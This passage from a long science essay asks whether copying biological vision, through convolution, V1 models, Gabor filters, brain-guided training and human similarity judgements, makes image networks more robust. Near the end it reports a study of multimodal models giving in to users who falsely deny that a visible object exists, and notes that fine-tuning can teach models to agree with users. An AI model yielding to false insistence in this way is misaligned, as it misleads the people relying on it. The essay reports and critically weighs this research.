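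The researchers then extract information from the network by changing its input slightly. To find the outline of a cup, for example, they move one small patch of the cup and have the network predict the next frame. The network has learned that parts of an object move together, so in its prediction the rest of the cup moves too, but the table doesn't. Comparing the predictions with and without the change shows which pixels belong to the cup. This is "zero-shot" because the network needs no labelled examples of outlines.

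From a stereo pair of images, the network judged which of two points was farther away with over 90% accuracy. It was competitive at tracking movement with programs trained on labelled data, and matched several of them at outlining objects. It came close to 100% on most parts of a test of simple physics, such as what happens to a stack when a hand moves the bottom object. A version trained on only 132 hours from one child did about as well on most tasks.

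A comparison between learners with the same experience bears on premise 3. V-JEPA2, another network that learns from video, also came close to 100% on the physics test after its usual training, but not after training on the children's recordings. The researchers' own network did substantially worse when they hid equal amounts of both frames. The children's video was therefore enough for a learner with one set of biases but not for learners with others. Aw and colleagues describe their position as a form of "architectural nativism", in which the learning machinery is innate and the knowledge is learned. In their network, the innate part also includes short, hand-written programs that turn predictions into outlines or distances.

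This network still falls far short of a child. It doesn't learn the names of things or recognise categories such as dogs and chairs. It works with pairs of frames, so it can't remember an object that has gone out of sight. Aw and colleagues had few matching measurements from children, so they compared the network with other programs and assumed that people would score nearly perfectly. The tests included changes of lighting, partly hidden objects and upside-down pictures, but not object recognition under blur or noise, so they provide little evidence about the robustness that premise 2 mainly concerns.

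### An experiment that could separate them

Experience probably explains a large part of human robustness, since training on blur alone makes ordinary networks much more robust, and even a young child has seen a lot of blur. In the matched experiments, the same experience led to different results in learners with different biases, but the biases that helped were quite general assumptions about time and motion. The evidence neither shows nor rules out that people inherit a specific resistance to blur or noise.

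A better test would vary both the experience and the learner, and measure robustness directly. Researchers could raise one group of chicks with a clear, steadily lit object and another with the same object under frequent visual noise, then test both groups with noise. A chick's eye produces some blur, so the noise should be something the eye can't produce, such as random pixels or missing patches. Networks would learn from recordings of the same chambers, filtered to match what a chick's eye can resolve, and take the same test without labels.

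If chicks raised with noise could cope with it and the other chicks could not, that would favour the ecological vision hypothesis. If both groups coped equally well, practice with noise would be unnecessary, but ordinary experience could still have taught the chicks something that carried over. Comparing the chicks with the networks would help settle whether it did. If a general learner trained on the clear recordings also coped with noise, the images alone would be enough to explain the ability. If it failed while the chicks succeeded, the difference would have to come from the chick's inherited way of learning or from something the recordings left out, such as how a chick chooses where to look. Training the networks on the exact views that individual chicks had chosen would narrow down the cause further.

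## Copying the structure of visual circuits

Premise 4 is that researchers can identify useful biases in biological vision and build them into machines. The most direct way to try this is to copy the wiring, which engineers have already done once, with great success, in the convolutional network.

### From a cat's visual cortex to convolution

In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats while showing moving bars of light to the animals. Some cells, which they called simple cells, responded to a bar at one angle in one place. Others, which they called complex cells, also preferred one angle but responded to a bar anywhere within a small region. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a complex cell collects signals from several simple cells that share a preferred angle.

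In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima used this idea to build the Neocognitron, a network for recognising patterns. One layer detected the same small patterns at every position, and the next responded if a pattern appeared anywhere in a small neighbourhood. Further pairs of layers did the same with larger and more complex patterns. Yann LeCun's 1989 network, LeNet, kept this basic structure but learned its filters by backpropagation, and AlexNet was a much larger network of the same kind.

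A strip of nine pixels is enough to show what the two kinds of layer do. Suppose the filter subtracts each pixel from the one to its right, and the next layer takes the largest value in each group of four:

| Pixels | Filter output | Largest in each group of four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 |
| 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 |

When an edge in the image moves by one pixel, a filter's output moves with it, but the final output stays the same. The design therefore assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together (locality), that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears (translation), and that small shifts don't matter.

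Convolution also leaves out much of the biology, including the noise in real neurons, the signals they send backwards as well as forwards, and their denser packing for the centre of gaze. xcorr's neuroscience blog post *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?* (2021) calls weight sharing across the image a crude approximation of biology. Convolution does not in itself make a network tolerate changes in size. *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* reports that networks were less tolerant of size changes than human brains, even after training on crops covering 8% to 100% of a picture. It suggests that convolution may make this worse by limiting how much of the image influences each unit.

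The experiment with unfamiliar alphabets showed that convolution made learning more efficient. But the networks that relied on texture and failed on noisy pictures in 2018 were also convolutional. Convolution was the first successful transfer from biology, and it made machines robust specifically to changes of position. Transformers have since shown that large networks don't need much of its built-in structure.

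### Networks that have learned nothing

If the structure of a convolutional network resembles that of the visual cortex, the network should respond to images in a similar way even before training. Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner tested this in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (2025). They compared the responses of dozens of wide networks with random weights to brain recordings from monkeys and people. ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study* reports that some of the convolutional networks came close to classic trained models. These networks reduced spatial detail and added filters from layer to layer. Making transformers and fully connected networks larger had little effect, according to Digital Watch's *New findings reveal untrained AI can mirror human brain responses*.

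Truzzi and Cusack (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain*, had already concluded that AlexNet's architecture contributed more than its learned weights to its resemblance to IT. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* used an evolutionary search to find architectures that match the brain. With random weights, these architectures matched it better than trained classifiers did. However, *Neural responses in early, but not late, visual cortex are well predicted* found that networks with random weights match only the early visual areas well.

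A network can resemble the brain by these measures and still be poor at recognising images. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), an untrained network matched human V1 better than a trained one, but it classified only 10.0% of images correctly, compared with 75.0% for the trained network. Its match to V1 was also very weak, with a correlation of 0.053.

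Bonner's laboratory later added a little learning in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (Passi, Robinson and Bonner, 2026). Its 11-layer network keeps its spatial filters fixed and learns only how to combine their outputs. It learns without labels, by keeping the combinations that vary most across natural images. To test the learned features, the researchers asked people to match new images to either the set that activated a unit most strongly or the set that activated it least. People were right 87% of the time for a network that had learned from 10,000 images and 68% for an untrained one, where chance was 50%. Learning from just 1,000 images also greatly improved the network's predictions of human brain responses.

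So the architecture gives a network a good head start, as one would expect of an inherited bias, but it doesn't replace learning. These experiments measured how closely the networks resembled brains and people; they didn't test performance under distribution shift.

### A model of V1 at the front of a network

Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, made the best-known attempt to copy more of the brain than convolution does. They first found that, across 30 networks, those that better predicted the responses of 102 neurons in macaque V1 were also more accurate under faint adversarial attacks (r = 0.85). But robustness may produce the resemblance to V1 rather than result from it, since the three networks with adversarial training were among the best at predicting V1 responses. The researchers therefore built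 the resemblance into networks and measured its effect on robustness.

Their network, VOneNet, replaces the first block of an ordinary network with a fixed model of V1, which processes each image in three steps:

1. **Filtering.** A bank of 512 Gabor filters covers the image. Each is a small patch of stripes that fades towards its edges, with the formula g(x, y) = exp(−x²/2a² − y²/2b²) × cos(2πfx + φ). Here x runs across the stripes and y along them, a and b set the size of the patch, f the fineness of the stripes and φ their position. The researchers drew the angles, sizes and finenesses at random from the distributions that other laboratories had recorded in monkeys.
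2. **Simple and complex cells.** Half the channels act as simple cells and set negative outputs to zero. The other half act as complex cells and combine two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. If a striped pattern slides past, one filter's output follows cos θ and the other's sin θ. Since cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, the combined response stays constant.
3. **Noise.** Each unit's response r becomes r + √r × z, where z is a fresh random number from a standard bell curve. Stronger responses therefore get more noise, as in real neurons.

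The noise on an average response is larger than the response itself. The model scales the average response to 0.324 spikes, the value for monkey neurons in a 25-millisecond window, which gives the noise a standard deviation of 0.57. Later layers can still extract a signal because they combine many units. The noise stays on during training and use, and the rest of the network learns in the normal way.

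Dapello and colleagues compared their version of ResNet-50 with the ordinary one and with two networks whose training aimed at robustness:

| Network | Ordinary photographs | Corruptions (ImageNet-C) | Adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 38.8% | 16.4% |
| With adversarial training | 62.4% | 32.3% | 52.3% |
| Trained on noisy and restyled images | 74.1% | 52.6% | 17.3% |
| With the V1 model | 71.7% | 40.0% | 51.1% |

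The 18% improvement given in the paper's abstract is an average over corruptions and attacks. Accuracy rose by about 35 points on attacks but only about one point on corruptions. The attacks also made only small changes to the images. Those that capped the change to each pixel value allowed at most 1/255, a quarter of the limit in the tests that Reznik and colleagues report for strong defended classifiers.

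### How much of it was the noise?

Because each part of the model corresponds to something in V1, the researchers could remove or alter the parts one at a time and train the network again. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the full model:

| Alteration | Corruptions | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | +1.5 | −30.6 |
| No complex cells | +0.6 | −4.5 |
| No simple cells | −4.8 | −2.0 |
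| No filters for fine detail | +1.9 | −3.8 |
| No filters for coarse detail | −0.7 | −1.6 |
| Filter settings spread evenly, not as in monkeys | −1.1 | +0.4 |

Without noise, accuracy under attack falls to about 20%, only four points above the ordinary ResNet-50. But adding the same kind of noise to the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50 gave less than half the full model's gain in robustness. This may be because a trainable first layer can learn to make its signals stand out from the noise, whereas with a fixed one the later layers have to learn to handle it.

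The last row matters most for the strong version of the argument from evolution, which holds that the brain's particular biases account for its robustness. Spreading the filter settings evenly over the biological range, rather than matching the monkey distributions, made no clear difference under attack and lowered the score on corrupted images by about one point. The network seems to need a varied set of striped filters but not the particular mixture found in monkeys. Dapello and colleagues also point out that their model predicts V1 responses about equally well with and without noise, although its robustness differs greatly between the two. So resemblance to V1, at least as they measured it, can't be what made the network robust.

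### Filters too coarse for the shortcut

Fixed filters might also help by making some shortcuts hard to learn. Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2019), in *Adding biological constraints to CNNs makes image classification more human-like and robust*, trained ordinary convolutional networks on images with fine, artificial details that predicted the label, and the networks were prone to learning these details. A Gabor filter that covers many pixels responds only weakly to a pattern one or two pixels wide, so a network that receives its input through such filters is less able to rely on patterns that small.

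Evans, Malhotra and Bowers (2021), in *Biological convolutions improve DNN robustness to noise and generalisation*, added fixed banks of filters to standard networks. The networks with Gabor filters tolerated noise better, relied less on shortcuts, and had around 20 to 35% higher accuracy on new sets of images that differed in kind from the training images. This gain is much larger than the V1 model's on ImageNet-C, but the two experiments measured different things. Evans and colleagues designed their test sets for a particular kind of generalisation, while ImageNet-C is a general collection of corruptions.

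A 2026 experiment by Kang, Baek and Paik gives similar results for the shift from photographs to sketches, which people handle well. *Making neural networks more neural* (Freeman, 2026) describes how they replaced AlexNet's first layer with fixed Gabor filters and trained the network on pictures of seven classes of object, such as dogs and elephants. After training on photographs, it recognised sketches well, while conventional networks did poorly. In control tests, other kinds of filter worked less well, and so did Gabor filters that could change during training.

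The fixed filters seem to have kept the network from adapting too closely to photographs. About six dimensions captured most of the variation in its first layer, compared with about nine in a conventional network. In a later layer, the conventional network tended to group images by style, separating photographs from sketches, while the Gabor network grouped them by object. The researchers also concluded that their network relied more on shape, but Freeman considers their test of texture weak because it used shuffled pieces of pictures instead of real textures such as bark or fur.

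These results are fairly good for a hand-built bias, but they come from small or old networks. Gabor-like filters are also not unique to brains, since training on photographs alone can produce them. The biologically inspired networks may have benefited less from the shape of their filters than from keeping those filters fixed during training.

### Adding the rest of the visual system

Before signals reach V1, cells in the retina and in a relay called the lateral geniculate nucleus compare a small spot with its surroundings. If the spot has a brightness of 60 and its surroundings 50, the difference is 10, and it stays 10 if everything brightens by 100. On-centre cells become more active when the spot brightens, and off-centre cells when it darkens. Freeman notes that networks usually lack these two separate pathways, and that combining both in one cortical neuron can produce a receptive field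 much like a Gabor filter.

*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) put a simulation of pre-cortical processing in front of a standard network and found that the network coped better with common image corruptions. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025) then combined such a stage with the V1 model from VOneNet in a family of networks called EVNets. Training these networks on altered copies of the images improved them further, so the copied structure and the extra training data apparently don't provide exactly the same benefits.

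**Divisive normalisation** divides each neuron's response by the activity of its neighbours. In a simple version,

response of cell i = dᵢ / (s + sum of all the d's)

where dᵢ is the cell's input and s is a small constant. Take three cells with inputs of 10, 20 and 30, and let s = 1. Their responses are 0.164, 0.328 and 0.492. If fog halves the contrast, the inputs fall to 5, 10 and 15, but the responses fall by less than 2%. Wichmann and Geirhos count this mechanism among the standard parts of models of spatial vision, and Dapello and colleagues named it as something to add to VOneNet.

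So far, there is better evidence that divisive inhibition is realistic than that it is useful. *Inhibition benefits neural system identification* trained networks to predict recordings from animals. Most first-layer filters were noisy in the basic network and in versions with batch normalisation, which engineers commonly use. With divisive inhibition, many filters resembled those in the retina and V1. This doesn't show that the network recognises objects more robustly. A large gain on low-contrast images is also unlikely, because the best ordinary networks had already overtaken people on them by 2021.

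**Foveated sampling** gives a network high resolution at one point and progressively less around it, like an eye. The network can then take several looks at a picture and combine them. Jang and Tong made AlexNet more robust just by blurring the outer parts of its training pictures, so a fixed gaze and a blurring filter may provide much of the benefit without new circuitry.

**Recurrent connections** let a network revise its initial output. This could help when part of an object is hidden, and in 2018 Tang and colleagues linked recurrent processing to completing such objects. Recurrence seems to do little against adversarial attacks. CORnet-S, one of the networks that Dapello and colleagues started from, is recurrent and modelled on the ventral visual stream, yet the stronger attacks reduced its accuracy nearly to chance, as they did for AlexNet and ResNet-50. People also still outperformed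 networks on blurred images and silhouettes in tests designed to limit recurrent processing in the brain. This suggests that recurrence isn't the main reason for their advantage, although the 200 milliseconds used in those tests leaves time for some feedback.

Making a model more biologically realistic does not automatically make it more robust, or vice versa. In 2023, a team including Beyeler noted that the best models of V1 had come from training on adversarial examples and heavily altered data, but still failed to reproduce important properties of V1 that arise from its circuitry.

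### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

Several of these mechanisms make adversarial robustness harder to measure. The usual attack relies on the network's gradient. If noise or an abrupt step in the network hides the gradient, the attack fails, but a change to the image that fools the network still exists, and a better attack can find it.

Rounding is the simplest example. If a layer rounds its values to whole numbers, a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the layer's output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the attacker has no direction to follow. The attacker can instead replace the rounding with a smooth curve when calculating the gradient, then test the resulting image on the real network.

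Noise makes the gradient different each time. Suppose that the true gradient at a pixel is 1 and that noise adds an error with a standard deviation of 5. In the simplified network whose score is a weighted sum of its pixels, the attack becomes stronger as the attacker averages more gradients:

| Gradients averaged | Pixels changed in the right direction | Strength compared with a noiseless gradient |
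|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 16% |
| 10 | 74% | 47% |
| 100 | 98% | 95% |

The network is the same in all three rows, but an evaluator who used one gradient would see an attack about six times weaker than the network allows.

Dapello and colleagues tried to account for this problem by averaging ten gradients at each step of their attacks. They cite earlier work by Athalye and colleagues in which averaging over the randomness often made such defences far less effective. They also checked that larger changes to the images eventually reduced accuracy to 0% and that attacks with more steps did more damage. If a network failed these checks, its gradients would probably be hidden from the attack, but passing the checks doesn't prove that no stronger attack exists.

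Their most convincing test was to switch the noise off during the attack, so that it could no longer disturb the gradient. The network kept over half of its gain in robustness. Training with noise had evidently made the later layers more robust, and the rest of the gain depended on noise being present during the attack.

A more recent defence shows that initial results can be misleading. "Ensemble everything everywhere", published in 2024, drew on biology by giving a network several noisy copies of each image at different resolutions. It then combined predictions from several layers so that no single layer dominated. The network withstood standard attacks without adversarial training. Attackers' changes to the images also began to look to people like the intended wrong answer, which seemed to show that the network used human-like features. A later re-evaluation found that the randomness and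 the method of combining predictions had hidden the gradients. Once the attack allowed for both, most of the apparent robustness disappeared.

This is a reason to be sceptical of any biologically inspired defence that relies on noise, rounding or randomly chosen points of gaze until someone has tested it with an attack designed for it. Corruption tests don't have this problem, because they don't use the network's gradients.

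### What a generic regulariser could match

A regulariser is anything that discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, such as a penalty on large weights or random changes to the images. If a generic regulariser gives the same robustness as a copied visual circuit, there is little reason to think the circuit's robustness comes from its resemblance to the brain.

Ordinary training methods handle corruptions much better than the V1 model does. The network trained on noisy and restyled images scored 52.6% on ImageNet-C, compared with 40.0% for the one with the V1 model, and lost less accuracy on clean photographs. Against attacks, adversarial training did about as well as the V1 model on the same tests, but it lost more clean accuracy and took more computing time. VOneNet's advantage was that it improved robustness to attacks without losing accuracy on corruptions or needing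 special training images.

The noise in VOneNet is close to a generic regulariser. Its strength varies with the size of the response, as in real neurons, but the experiments don't include equally strong noise without this pattern, so they can't show whether the pattern matters. Other ideas borrowed from biology are designed as regularisers. In *Beyond topography*, Truong and Hasson report that topographic regularisation, which encourages an orderly, brain-like layout of units, makes convolutional networks more robust. To test whether the brain-like layout is responsible, one would want to compare it with an equally strong penalty based on an arbitrary layout.

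Convolution has held up best as a way to learn from less data and cope with changes in position. The evidence for fixed Gabor filters is the next strongest, because other filters did worse in the experiment with sketches. The benefit of such structure may shrink as data grows. Passi and colleagues found that starting with their label-free learning improved a network's later match to the brain when it had 1,000 labelled images, but made little difference with 10,000.

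## Training networks to match brains and human judgements

To copy a circuit, engineers have to know which part of it matters, and that is hard to tell. In VOneNet's model of V1, for example, noise contributed far more to robustness than the monkey-like mixture of filters did. Another approach is to train a network to respond to images in a similar way to a brain. If useful biases shape the brain's responses, the network may pick them up without anyone having to identify them. Sinz and colleagues proposed this in 2019, and several laboratories have tried it with recordings from mice, monkeys and people.

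### Adding a brain to the objective

A brain and a network have different numbers of units, and no unit in one has an obvious counterpart in the other. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, got round this by comparing similarities. They treated the responses of all the recorded neurons to an image as a list of numbers and subtracted the average response. They then took the cosine of the angle between the lists for two images, which is 1 if the two patterns of activity match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. They did the same for the units of a network, and trained the network to minimise

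L = L_task + α × [arctanh(S_network) − arctanh(S_brain)]²

L_task is the ordinary penalty for wrong labels. S_network and S_brain are the similarities of the same two images in the network and in the brain, and α sets how much a mismatch between them counts. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary training. The arctanh function stretches the scale near 1 and −1, so the same mismatch is penalised more there. If the brain's similarity is 0.6 and the network's is 0.2, the squared difference after applying arctanh is 0.24. If they are 0.95 and 0.55, the gap is still 0.4 but the squared difference is 1.47.

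A simpler method trains the network to predict each neuron's response. Li and colleagues argue that this is a looser constraint, because a final layer of adjustable weights can produce the right predictions from quite differently arranged features.

### Mice that made a network more robust

The researchers showed mice 5,100 greyscale photographs, most of them only once, while recording from thousands of neurons in V1. Mice don't see as well as primates, but genetic tools make it possible to record about 8,000 of their neurons at once. The responses were so noisy that similarities between photographs, when calculated from single viewings, had a correlation of only 0.39 with similarities averaged over repeated viewings. So the researchers trained a small network to predict the neurons' responses, taking into account the mouse's pupils and running speed, and used its less noisy predictions as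 the target. Similarities calculated from these predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with the averages.

A ResNet-18 then learned to sort small greyscale photographs into ten classes while also matching the mouse similarities. At the highest level of random noise, it classified about 50% of the photographs correctly, compared with about 20% for the same network trained without the mouse data. Matching the raw recordings didn't improve accuracy as much.

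There were two control targets. One was the mouse similarities shuffled between images, and the other came from a layer of VGG-19, a network trained on ImageNet. Both improved robustness to noise, but less than the mouse data did. The researchers also searched for the smallest change to each image that would fool each network, measured by the largest change to any pixel value:

| Network | Median change needed to fool it | Compared with ordinary training |
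|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0025 | 1.0 |
| Matched to VGG-19 | 0.0028 | 1.1 |
| Matched to shuffled mouse data | 0.0030 | 1.2 |
| Matched to mouse V1 | 0.0034 | 1.4 |
| Adversarial training | 0.029 | 11.6 |

The shuffled target, which no longer linked the images to the mouse's responses, produced more than half of the gain in this table. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving the network any demanding second task. The rest depends on the mouse data but is small. Adversarial training, which targets exactly this kind of attack, made the network more than eight times as hard to fool as the mouse data did. Li and colleagues point out that adversarial training protects less well against other kinds of attack, and that engineers could combine the two methods.

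Even the part of the benefit that depends on mouse data may have little to do with the mouse's visual system. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) found a correlation of 0.83 between the image similarities predicted from V1 and the similarities of the images' pixels, so pixel similarity accounts for about 69% of the variation in the V1 similarities. The paper also tested pixel similarity in the same kind of training objective. If pixel similarity works as well as neural data, engineers can get the same benefit without recording from animals.

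### From monkey V1 to the human temporal lobe

In *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021) used the simpler method of predicting responses. They recorded from 458 V1 neurons in two macaques that saw about 24,000 greyscale photographs for 120 milliseconds each. A version of VGG-19 then learned to sort small photographs into 200 classes and to predict how the neurons would respond to them, using the same early layers for both tasks. The responses it learned to predict came from a separate network trained on the recordings, as in the mouse experiment.

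Although its training included no distorted pictures, the network did better than an ordinary one on 9 of 14 kinds of corruption. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the neural responses between pictures. Among networks trained with different weights on the two tasks, those that predicted the neural responses better also tended to be more robust.

The researchers also tested whether a network can become robust by matching another network's responses to clean pictures. They trained the early layers of one network on distorted pictures, then recorded its responses to clean ones. A second network, which saw only clean pictures but was trained to match these responses, was nearly as robust as the first in most cases. So the method can work if the target is robust.

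Monkey data improved networks' performance on images with noise, blur and digital distortions, but not on images with weather such as snow and fog. Jang and Tong's networks, trained on strongly blurred pictures, also improved with noise but not with fog, frost or snow. This similarity suggests that matching V1 helps by teaching a network to ignore fine detail.

Recordings from later stages of the ventral visual stream might carry additional information. In 2022 Dapello and colleagues reported that aligning a network with macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex made it more robust to adversarial attacks and brought its behaviour closer to people's. *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared several stages of the stream in people, using high-resolution fMRI scans from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection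 of brain responses to photographs. Its main results come from one person who saw 9,841 pictures.

For each of seven brain regions, the researchers trained a network to predict the region's response to a photograph. They then trained seven copies of ResNet-18 to sort photographs into 50 classes. Each copy had an extra output trained to match the predicted response of one region. The training loss was the ordinary task loss plus α times the squared difference between this output and the predicted response. The researchers removed the extra output before attacking the networks.

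All seven guided networks resisted attacks better than the controls. Guidance from V1 and V2 helped least, V4 helped more, and three regions further along helped still more. TO, a region towards the side of the brain where the temporal and occipital lobes meet, helped most. The order was the same for several kinds of attack, including AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. It was also the same for another set of images and when the networks' features were used to write captions. Scans of three other people gave a similar order.

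That order fits the idea that the brain makes its representations more robust from stage to stage, but there are other explanations. TO had the cleanest fMRI signal and the most predictable responses, which the researchers acknowledge might explain its lead. The mouse experiment supports that possibility, because noisy recordings helped much less than cleaned-up ones from the same neurons. The method may also favour later regions, because every network had to match its brain region using its final features, just before the labels. V1 responds to small edges, so it is an odd match for a network's last stage. In the mouse experiment, where V1 could be matched to any of five layers, training usually settled on an early one.

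### How good were the controls?

Shao and colleagues trained two shuffled control networks, whose extra output had to match the brain's predicted response to a different, randomly chosen picture. Neither became more robust. This rules out some explanations, such as a benefit from merely adding brain-like noise, but it is a weak test of whether the target has to come from a brain. When the target is unrelated to the picture, the network can do no better than give the average response every time, and it can learn that in the extra output alone, without changing its other features. The shuffled targets therefore constrain the network less than the real data do.

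A third control is better in this respect because its target, which came from an untrained network with random weights, depended on the picture. This target didn't help either, but the random network had learned nothing about photographs, whereas the network that stood in for the brain had trained on nearly 9,000 of them. A fairer control would train a network to predict something else about the same photographs, such as the words people use to describe them, and then use it to guide another network in the same way.

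Shao and colleagues also compared guidance with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Stronger weight decay makes a network's output change more gradually as the image changes, which makes attacks harder. They trained five networks with different amounts of weight decay, chosen to cover about the same range of smoothness as the guided networks. At similar levels of smoothness, the guided networks withstood attacks designed for another network better, and those guided by later regions followed shape more often when it conflicted with texture, so guidance does more than smooth the output.

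Its practical usefulness is harder to judge. The experiment mainly measured the share of its ordinary accuracy that each network kept under attack. This measure suits a comparison between brain regions, but the experiment did not include an adversarially trained network as a baseline.

### A correlation of 0.98

If brain data improve robustness, engineers would like to know which property of the data is responsible, so they can build it into networks without scanning anyone. The leading candidate was a preference for coarse detail, which results with blur had suggested. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on the networks guided by human brains in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*.

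Spatial frequency measures how fine a detail is, in cycles across the image, where a cycle is one light and one dark stripe. The outline of a face involves low frequencies, and the texture of its skin involves high ones. In 2023 Subramanian and colleagues found that people's recognition of objects depends heavily on a narrow middle band of frequencies, which they called the human channel. Noise in this band severely impaired recognition, while noise at other frequencies had little effect.

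To find out which frequencies a network relied on, the researchers attacked it. An attack can change each pixel only slightly, so it concentrates on whatever the network is most sensitive to. Splitting the successful changes into frequencies therefore gives a profile of the network's sensitivities. The researchers compared the profiles of the seven guided networks and three controls with that of an ordinary network, and correlated the differences with gains in robustness:

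| Band (cycles per image) | Rank correlation with robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 (human channel) | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

With ten networks, a rank correlation of 0.98 means that ranking them by reliance on the human channel gives almost the same order as ranking them by robustness. Swapping two pairs of neighbours in one ranking could account for the difference. On this evidence alone, one might well conclude that training on brain data improves robustness by making networks use the same frequencies as people.

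The researchers then tried to produce the preference directly. They trained new ResNet-18s on the same 50 classes, without brain data, and altered 30% or 50% of the training pictures. In each altered picture, they left one band of frequencies intact and moved the stripes at all other frequencies to random positions without changing their strength. This destroyed any recognisable structure outside the intact band, so the network could get useful information only from that band. The researchers trained five networks for each condition and attacked them at seven strengths.

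Networks trained to use the human channel became less robust than ordinary ones, and those trained on more altered pictures did worse. Training with low frequencies left robustness about the same or improved it slightly. The guided networks had shifted towards both bands, so the researchers also trained networks on a mixture of the two kinds of altered picture. These were also less robust than ordinary networks.

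The training shifted the low-frequency networks much further towards low frequencies than the brain-guided ones had shifted, but they gained less robustness. If that shift were the main cause of the guided networks' robustness, a larger shift should have produced a larger gain. In most comparisons, the new networks also remained about as unlike the brain as ordinary ones. A conference abstract by Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge*, reports no gain from any of the imposed preferences when the researchers used filters and added noise instead of moving the stripes.

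The frequency band used in the method needs checking. The paper defines the human channel as 28 to 56 cycles per image, but the formula for the altered pictures centres the intact band on 2^4.5, or about 23 cycles, and makes it about one octave wide. That would preserve mainly 16 to 32 cycles, which barely overlaps with the band that gave the correlation of 0.98. The paper reports that reliance rose in the targeted range, so the formula may contain an error. If the formula is correct, the experiment imposed a preference for a neighbouring band rather than the human one. The result for low frequencies doesn't depend on this.

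The experiment shows why a correlation can't identify a bias. Brain guidance changes many properties of a network at once, and guidance from some regions changes all of them more than guidance from others. Any property that changes steadily with the strength of this effect will correlate with robustness, whether or not it contributes to it. The ten networks are also not independent evidence, because they were all made by the same method.

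Shao and colleagues suspect the cause is how a network arranges its categories. In the guided networks, pictures of the same category lie closer together and are easier to separate from other categories. A preference for certain frequencies could be a by-product, since features that stay the same across pictures of an object tend to be coarse. They also report that imposing only the coarse geometry of human brain responses on a network gives a similar benefit. If so, the useful property might be simple enough to specify without brain scans, and it need not be unique to brains.

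### Asking people instead of scanning them

People's judgements are much cheaper to collect than recordings of their brains. A common task shows someone three pictures and asks which is the odd one out, which amounts to choosing the two that belong together. If s_ij is the similarity of pictures i and j in a network, the network's probability of pairing them is

P(i and j together) = e^(s_ij) / (e^(s_ij) + e^(s_ik) + e^(s_jk))

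Suppose the network gives a cat and a dog a similarity of 2, and gives a car a similarity of 0 to each. The probability that it pairs the cat with the dog is then 0.79. Training adjusts the similarities so that the pairs people choose become more likely.

In 2025 Muttenthaler and colleagues published a method in *Nature* for matching large vision models to human judgements. They trained a teacher network to imitate those judgements, then used it to adjust the internal similarities of existing models that had learned from very large image collections. The adjusted models were better at learning new categories from a few examples and at coping with distribution shift. Sucholutsky and Griffiths had used information theory in 2023 to argue that representations aligned with people's should support robust learning from little data.

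Training on human judgements is probably the most practical of these methods, because it improves models that are already good and doesn't need an animal or a scanner. But it also has the least connection to the argument from evolution. People group a toaster with a kettle because they know what kitchens are for, and they can't have inherited that knowledge. A network that learns from such judgements may generalise better because it has received more knowledge about the world, as it would from better labels.

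### Are brain-like models more robust in general?

Other evidence comes from comparing existing models without training them to match brains or human judgements. The largest such survey, by Hoak and colleagues (2025), covered 118 vision models. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the survey found models more aligned with people tended to be more robust to adversarial attacks, but that the relationship was complex and depended on the measure of alignment.

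Even a strong relationship between human-likeness and robustness could arise because robustness makes a model more human-like. Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*. As a video plays, its frames trace a path through the space of possible responses, and earlier work found that this path is straighter in human perception than in the raw pixels. They measured the angle between successive steps of the path in many networks. Adversarial training made the path straighter, although its objective contained nothing about video or brains. Training for robustness to ordinary corruptions didn't have this effect, and V1-like filters straightened the path in the early stages of a network but not reliably in the later ones. Robust networks still differ from people in some ways, since the strongest defended classifiers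 disagreed with people about images designed to separate them.

Shah and colleagues studied a different kind of robustness, which they call resistance to gaslighting, in models that accept both pictures and text. After a model answers a question about a picture, the user insists on something false, for instance that an object in plain view isn't there. The researchers tested 12 openly available models with 6,400 such exchanges each, and measured how well each model's visual features predicted fMRI responses in six brain regions of eight people.

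Models that predicted early visual cortex (V1 to V3) better gave in less often, with a correlation of −0.441 (95% interval −0.740 to −0.031, which just excludes zero). The correlation stayed negative whichever model the researchers left out. It was strongest for denying that an object exists, at −0.597 (p = 0.040).

This is weak evidence. The overall correlation between brain alignment and giving in was −0.255, which is not statistically significant. A conventional test of the −0.441 result with 12 models gives a p-value of about 0.15. The result for denying objects was the only significant one among 30 combinations of brain region and type of manipulation, and one or two would be expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Even if the relationship is real, it may not be causal, because nobody changed a model's brain alignment to see whether it then gave in less. The models also differ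 in size, design and training, any of which could affect both measurements. For example, fine-tuning on human feedback can teach a model to agree with its users regardless of its visual features.

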